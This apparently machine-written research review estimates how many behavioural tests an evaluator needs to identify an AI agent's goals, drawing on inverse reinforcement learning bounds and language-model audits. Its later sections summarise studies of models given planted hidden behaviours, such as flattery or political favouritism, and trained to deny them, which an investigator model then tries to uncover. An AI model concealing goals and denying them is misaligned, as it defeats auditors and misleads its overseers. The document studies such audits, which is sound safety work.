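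Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, asked models that process both text and images to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a robot had carried out an instruction. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across reworded instructions for the same recording. One model, RoboReward-8B, gave the same rating every time for the same wording but still varied by 0.18 between wordings, so repeating the same wording could not average out any of its variation.

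Some of these differences reversed the verdict. When the rewording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 rated 30% of the recordings a success under one wording and a failure under another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16%. The researchers had discarded any rewording that at least one of three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged to have changed the meaning. In a comparison with human judgments, this filter caught 24 of the 25 changes in meaning that people noticed. An evaluator needs a similar check, because if a variant changes what some goal predicts, the evaluator would mistake a legitimate difference for noise.

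Other work suggests that both kinds of noise are common. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed in 81% to 97% of cases, and had mixed results in the rest. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions when the wording changed. These studies used different models and tasks, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't isolate the persistent noise.

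Stronger models may be more consistent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that strong models gave the same yes/no answer to nearly every rephrasing of a question, while weaker models' answers split almost evenly between yes and no. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent capability gains had brought only small improvements in reliability, measured partly by consistency across runs and robustness to changes in the input.

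Stable answers are easy to misread as evidence of a goal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measures which values models favor, using settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic. It argues that the rankings "reflect genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise" because they are stable across identical runs. This stability rules out independent noise but not an error tied to the wording. The paper's five differently worded templates are a better safeguard against that error. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option, then reverses the order of the options or changes their labels. If the choice changes too, the model is responding to the presentation rather than expressing a preference.

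### How many separate tests the variants are worth

Variants help with persistent noise only to the extent that their errors are separate. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent responses n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)κ).

Here κ is the correlation between the errors in two responses from the same set. The denominator is called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. As n grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/κ.

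| Correlation κ | 5 responses | 10 responses | 50 responses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Repeated judgments of the same answer can be highly correlated even when a model's output is partly random. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and sampled ten judgments per answer. On the set in which half the answers were correct, the correlation between judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation was not clearly related to model size.

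Majority voting achieves little when repeated tests tend to make the same error. In Zhang and Martinez's simulations, the majority of ten independent judgments was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 86% for a single judgment. When the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the majority was right only 86.5% of the time. In their model, each item has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average error rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.5, even unlimited repetition of one test leaves a 7.7% chance that the majority is wrong.

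Rewordings can be just as redundant. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule. The correlation between variants of the same rule is about 0.90, so the 45 variants are worth about 1.1 independent questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the text of open-ended responses from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.82 for responses to the same prompt and 0.78 for reworded prompts, so rewording made little difference.

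The formula also gives the number of variants to prepare. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges it to show that matching n₀ independent responses takes

n₀(1 − κ) / (1 − n₀κ)

correlated ones. Suppose the evaluator wants the equivalent of five separate tests between g1 and g8. This takes 9 variants if κ is 0.1 and 29 if κ is 0.171, the correlation that *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured when the same prompts recurred across several models and instructions. If κ is 0.2 or more, no number of variants is enough. These figures are rough guides to the error rate, because the formula describes the variance of an average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends modeling the correlated responses directly, with the same kind of beta distribution that Zhang and Martinez use.

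Tests that differ in more than wording or color are usually more useful. If the evaluator can put any set of objects in the side room, 64 different rooms contain object 1, and each separates g1 from g8. Testing the agent in five of them would reduce the error to 0.9% if its errors in different rooms were unrelated.

A short pilot is unlikely to show whether errors are correlated when a test is repeated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate this kind of correlation accurately enough for planning. It also warns that the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when test questions come from only a few separate sources, and language model evaluations often have two to ten. An evaluator with few distinct tests should therefore plan for a higher correlation than the pilot suggests.

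## Counting tests for reward-driven agents and language models

The counts so far apply when the evaluator already knows the response table. If an agent plans several moves ahead, the evaluator has to calculate the table by finding the best plan for every candidate reward in every test. For a trained language model, the evaluator usually has to estimate it from samples. Either step can take more observations than the tests themselves.

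### Learning where the moves lead

To predict a plan, the evaluator has to know where each move leads. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many moves the evaluator must observe to learn this well enough. In their setting, the evaluator already knows what the agent does in every place and looks for a reward that makes this behavior the best possible.

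The answer depends on a margin, β, which is unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann model. Let a₁ be the action the agent takes in some place, and let V be the value of the place where it lands, assuming that it then keeps to its policy. The problem is β-strictly separable if, for at least one reward function whose absolute values add up to 1,

E[V | a₁] − E[V | a] ≥ β

in every place and for every other action a. When β is small, a slight error about where the actions lead is enough to make the wrong one look best. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this condition. They proved that on the order of (n²/β²)·log(nk) observed moves are enough for n places and k actions, and that no finite number is enough when β is zero.

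The proof of the lower bound uses n problems, each with its own reward. The agent behaves identically in all of them, but the action it avoids leads to slightly different places. A short record of moves therefore barely distinguishes the problems, and Fano's inequality implies that the number of moves needed grows at least as fast as n·log n. With 1,024 places and fewer than about 830 observed moves, any method picks the wrong problem at least half the time. With eight places, the formula gives fewer than two moves, so the bound is informative only for large environments.

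The lower and upper bounds are far apart. In one of their simulations, with seven places, seven actions and a β of about 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 moves, while the 2019 theorem guarantees that roughly a billion are enough. All five methods they tried failed more than half the time with a number of moves near or below the lower bound.

None of these observations is a behavioral test. An evaluator who built the maze doesn't need them, because they already know where every move leads, but one working with a physical robot may need them all before the response table is reliable enough to use.

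### Agents that choose somewhat randomly

Bajgar and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the environment and β, now in the Boltzmann sense, but not the reward. In each query, the evaluator puts the agent in a chosen place and records what it does. The evaluator wants a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, earns at most ε less than the best one. This is easier than identifying the reward, because once the evaluator knows which of two moves is better, it doesn't need to know by how much.

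Their proof resembles the counting arguments for noisy tests. If no policy is good enough yet, then in at least one place any policy has a real chance of making a costly mistake. Watching the agent there must yield a minimum amount of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty by this minimum limits the expected number of queries to

4·h·A²(A − 1)³·S / (δ·(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where S is the number of places, A the number of actions, and h the initial uncertainty, which is at most ln 3 × S·A(A − 1). For small ε, the bound grows with 1/ε², as it did for goals that predict nearly the same behavior.

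The bound is far too high to use for planning how many queries to run. On 16 random 10×10 grids with β = 4, one version of the method met the target for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries. With four actions, the bound is about 1.5 trillion queries if γ is 0.9, and more than 20 billion for any γ. The successful version also differs slightly from the one the theorem covers, because it gives more weight to places that the learned policy would visit often. This weighting helped because the agent could start from only two places. The unweighted version did about as well as an older method.

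The experiments also show that a plausible rule for choosing tests, starting the agent where its actions are hardest to predict, can fail completely. One grid contains a jail cell that the agent can't leave, so all its actions there are equally good and it picks among them at random. An earlier method that used this rule never stopped querying the jail and learned nothing, because an unpredictable response is useful only if its probability differs between the candidate goals. Two rules based on expected information found the best policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

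### Choosing among environments

An evaluator with many environments has to decide which to use. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want a reward estimate that predicts good behavior in every environment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent's level of randomness, η, is known. This η plays the same role as the Boltzmann β.

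Their procedure has two phases. It first cycles through all the environments until the estimate is roughly right. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss in any of the environments is at most on the order of

d*·d / N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. N is the total number of trajectories, and d is the number of independent directions in which behavior in these environments can reveal the reward. The other factor, d*, adjusts d for noise and equals d/η if every move has a certain outcome.

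Suppose d = 10, η = 1 and the evaluator accepts a loss of 0.1. The formula then gives on the order of 1,000 trajectories, whether there are 20 environments or 200. Taking the environments in turn has a loss guarantee of d* times the number of environments, divided by N. With 1,000 environments, this guarantee requires on the order of 100,000 trajectories.

The first phase's guaranteed length still grows in proportion to the number of environments. A single pass through 1,000 environments uses 1,000 trajectories. The evaluator can't calculate how long this phase should last, because that depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the budget in their experiments, but skipping it usually worked better.

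In a test with 100 random mazes, the version without a first phase did as well with 20 trajectories as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. Both versions often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any of the three goals. The agent wanders at random in such mazes, which shows that it values all the other places equally.

Another test used sets of ten environments, each with 20 places and five actions. The rewards had separate weights for places and actions, so d was probably well above 10. The theorem guarantees an advantage over taking turns only if there are more environments than d, but choosing environments still helped when they differed unevenly. The worst loss on 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for choosing without the first phase, 0.196 for taking turns, and 0.244 for a single fixed environment. More testing in the original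 environments can't always eliminate this loss, because new environments may depend on aspects of the reward that none of the original ones reveals.

Choosing tests well doesn't change how slowly the estimates improve. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the reward's weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, with a matching lower bound when each move has only one possible outcome. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations.

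### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw an entire small grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trajectory. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers generated 100 trajectories, but the reported success rate of 98.9% suggests they left out a few.

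There are at least two explanations. The model may want only to reach the goal square and sometimes step onto the key by mistake, or it may also value keys somewhat. An evaluator needs a prediction from each explanation to choose between them, but the study doesn't provide any. Suppose that mistakes alone would produce a rate of 10% and that valuing keys raises it to 17%. For a Boltzmann agent with β = 1, that increase implies that the key is worth about 0.6 units.

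If the true rate is 17%, its KL divergence from the 10% rate is 0.023 nats per trial. At δ = 0.01, the leading count is then ln(100)/0.023, or about 200 independent trials. If the true rate is 10%, the count is about 230. An evaluator who has to fix the number of trials in advance needs about 500 to keep both kinds of error at 1%.

Seventeen pickups in 100 trials would favor a pickup rate of 17% over one of 10% by odds of about 10 to 1. But the 17% prediction came from those same trajectories, so it was bound to fit them well. A fair comparison needs about 200 new trials.

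A different test would probably need fewer trials. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key 67% of the time. This test is more informative because a model with no interest in keys would be indifferent between the paths. If such a model took each path half the time, the leading count would be about 75 trials. The evaluator would first have to check that the model doesn't prefer one of the paths when neither has a key.

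### Models with planted goals

Researchers can check an identification against the truth by training a model to have a particular goal and hiding that goal from the evaluator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained 56 models, four for each behavior, using different methods, and also trained them not to admit to the behavior. This makes a direct question nearly useless as a test, since models with different behaviors would give similar denials.

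The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each set of tools was tested in 896 runs, 16 per model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied prompts. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

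These success rates show how much a complete list helps. An evaluator who knew the 14 behaviors could name ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time without running any tests. The investigator didn't have the list, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that it often saw relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. For example, summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

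With a list of candidate goals, the counts from earlier sections would apply. Identifying one of fourteen equally likely goals takes at least four yes/no tests if the model answers consistently. The tests could instead be noisy detectors, with a separate kind of scenario for each behavior, in which a model displays the behavior 60% of the time if it has it and 10% of the time otherwise. At δ = 0.01 for each decision, rejecting a wrong behavior then takes about eight tests and accepting the right one about six, so going through the list takes about 60 tests on average.

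The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In an earlier exercise that the paper describes, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a single model.

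*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method for finding the objectives that training has rewarded. Obj-Disco compares a model's responses at successive stages of training. In each round, a second language model proposes objectives in plain words, and the method keeps the one that best explains the reward not yet accounted for. The evaluator needs the saved stages and the reward scores, so this is not a purely behavioral test.

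In the controlled experiments, the true reward combined three known objectives, and the researchers ran six trials in each setting. They trained new models on the objectives Obj-Disco had found, and these models earned more than 90% of the true reward that the original model earned. This shows that the discovered objectives lead to similar behavior, but a different set of objectives could pass the same check.

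In a case study, the researchers ran 34 trials on a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco found a harmful objective, such as being more permissive about illegal acts, in 58.8% of trials. A method limited to a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1%, and a method limited to three did so in 23.5%. Another language model decided which objectives were harmful, and nobody had planted them, so these figures don't measure accuracy against known answers.

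The researchers also showed people example responses and asked them which of four objectives the examples illustrated. People were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the leading count at δ = 0.01 would be about 34 judgments. But people who see the same misleading example are likely to make the same mistake, so the true number could be much higher.

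An evaluator can report how many objectives still fit an agent's behavior instead of naming one. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) calculates a probability distribution over rewards from a language model's responses, and treats a wide distribution as a sign that many rewards could explain the responses.

### How well the assumptions hold

The bounds assume that the response table and noise level are known, the candidate list is complete, and the trials are independent. The table compares these assumptions with the conditions in the three studies of language models' goals.

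| Study | Response table | Noise level | Complete list | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | Best moves known, but no rates for rival goals | Measured | No list | Not established |
| Chen and colleagues, planted objectives | Not available | Not measured separately | Known only to the researchers | Six trials per setting |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Partly measured, with 50 scenarios per model | Partly measured, in the same scenarios | Known only to the researchers | Repeated runs on the same 56 models |

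The key test depends on an accurate response table, because the evidence favors the wrong goal if blunders alone produce a rate above about 13% instead of the predicted 10%. Measuring a 10% rate to within three percentage points takes about 380 trials, more than the 200 needed for the test.

The table also depends on what the agent believes. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. An evaluator who assumed the model's internal picture of the grid was accurate could mistake these errors for evidence of a different goal.

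Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, analyze a case in which the evaluator can estimate the whole table. One of M known language models is answering, and the evaluator can sample from all of them beforehand. Let η now be the smallest separation between any two models on the test that separates them best, where the separation is the sum of the differences in their response probabilities. Identifying the model then takes at most

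(M − 1)·⌈(8/η²)·ln((M − 1)/δ)⌉

tests. The proof compares two models at a time, keeps the winner and moves on to the next.

Suppose there are 14 models and 14 yes/no tests, and every two models have response rates at least 50 percentage points apart on some test. To find tests that separate every pair by at least 30 points, with a 5% chance of failure, the procedure samples each model 1,223 times on each test, or about 240,000 samples in all. Identifying the unknown model then takes at most 1,612 tests at δ = 5%, so estimating the table of response rates is worthwhile mainly if the evaluator will use it many times.

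Both figures are upper limits, and the paper contains no experiments. For the maze with 10% errors, the same formula gives 112 tests, but repeating each group test until one response leads by two takes 7.3 tests in total on average.

Noise can vary widely between tests. GPT-OSS-20B always made a best move in open grids, but did so only 67% of the time in the most maze-like ones. In a yes/no test with that error rate, each bit of information would take about 12 responses instead of one. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that when an auditor compares two models' average outputs, the number of queries needed can also grow with the inverse square of the gap between them, even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier responses.

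A model with a planted goal may also have other habits from its original training, so the list of candidate goals may still be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such habits, so an investigator could correctly identify one of them and still fail the test.

Repeated runs of the same test are often not independent. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which covers how to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, therefore treats all the outputs for one question as a single result. Suppose an evaluator runs the key test ten times on each grid, and results on the same grid have a correlation of 0.2. By the design-effect formula, those ten runs are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, so matching 200 independent trials takes 560 runs on 56 grids. With only ten grids, even unlimited repetition would provide at most as much information as 50 independent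 trials.

Some audits of language models need fairly few queries. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) tests whether a paid service always runs the model it advertises or sometimes substitutes a cheaper one. In simulations with real model outputs, the service used a substitute either for 30% of all queries or for half of the queries on certain topics. Methods that learned during the audit which responses were suspicious detected the substitution in every run, after 78 to 130 queries. Detecting a substitution is a narrower task than identifying a goal, since the auditor doesn't have to identify the substitute.

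None of the three studies of language models' goals compares the number of tests it used with a theoretical bound. AuditBench limits how much text the investigator writes, which can't be converted directly into a number of tests. Its models could still support such a comparison. Researchers could write 50 scenarios for each of the 14 behaviors and run all 700 on 14 models, one with each behavior. This would take 9,800 runs and give a rough response table. They could then give investigators the table and the list of behaviors, count the tests the investigators run on the other models, and compare that number with the lower bounds.
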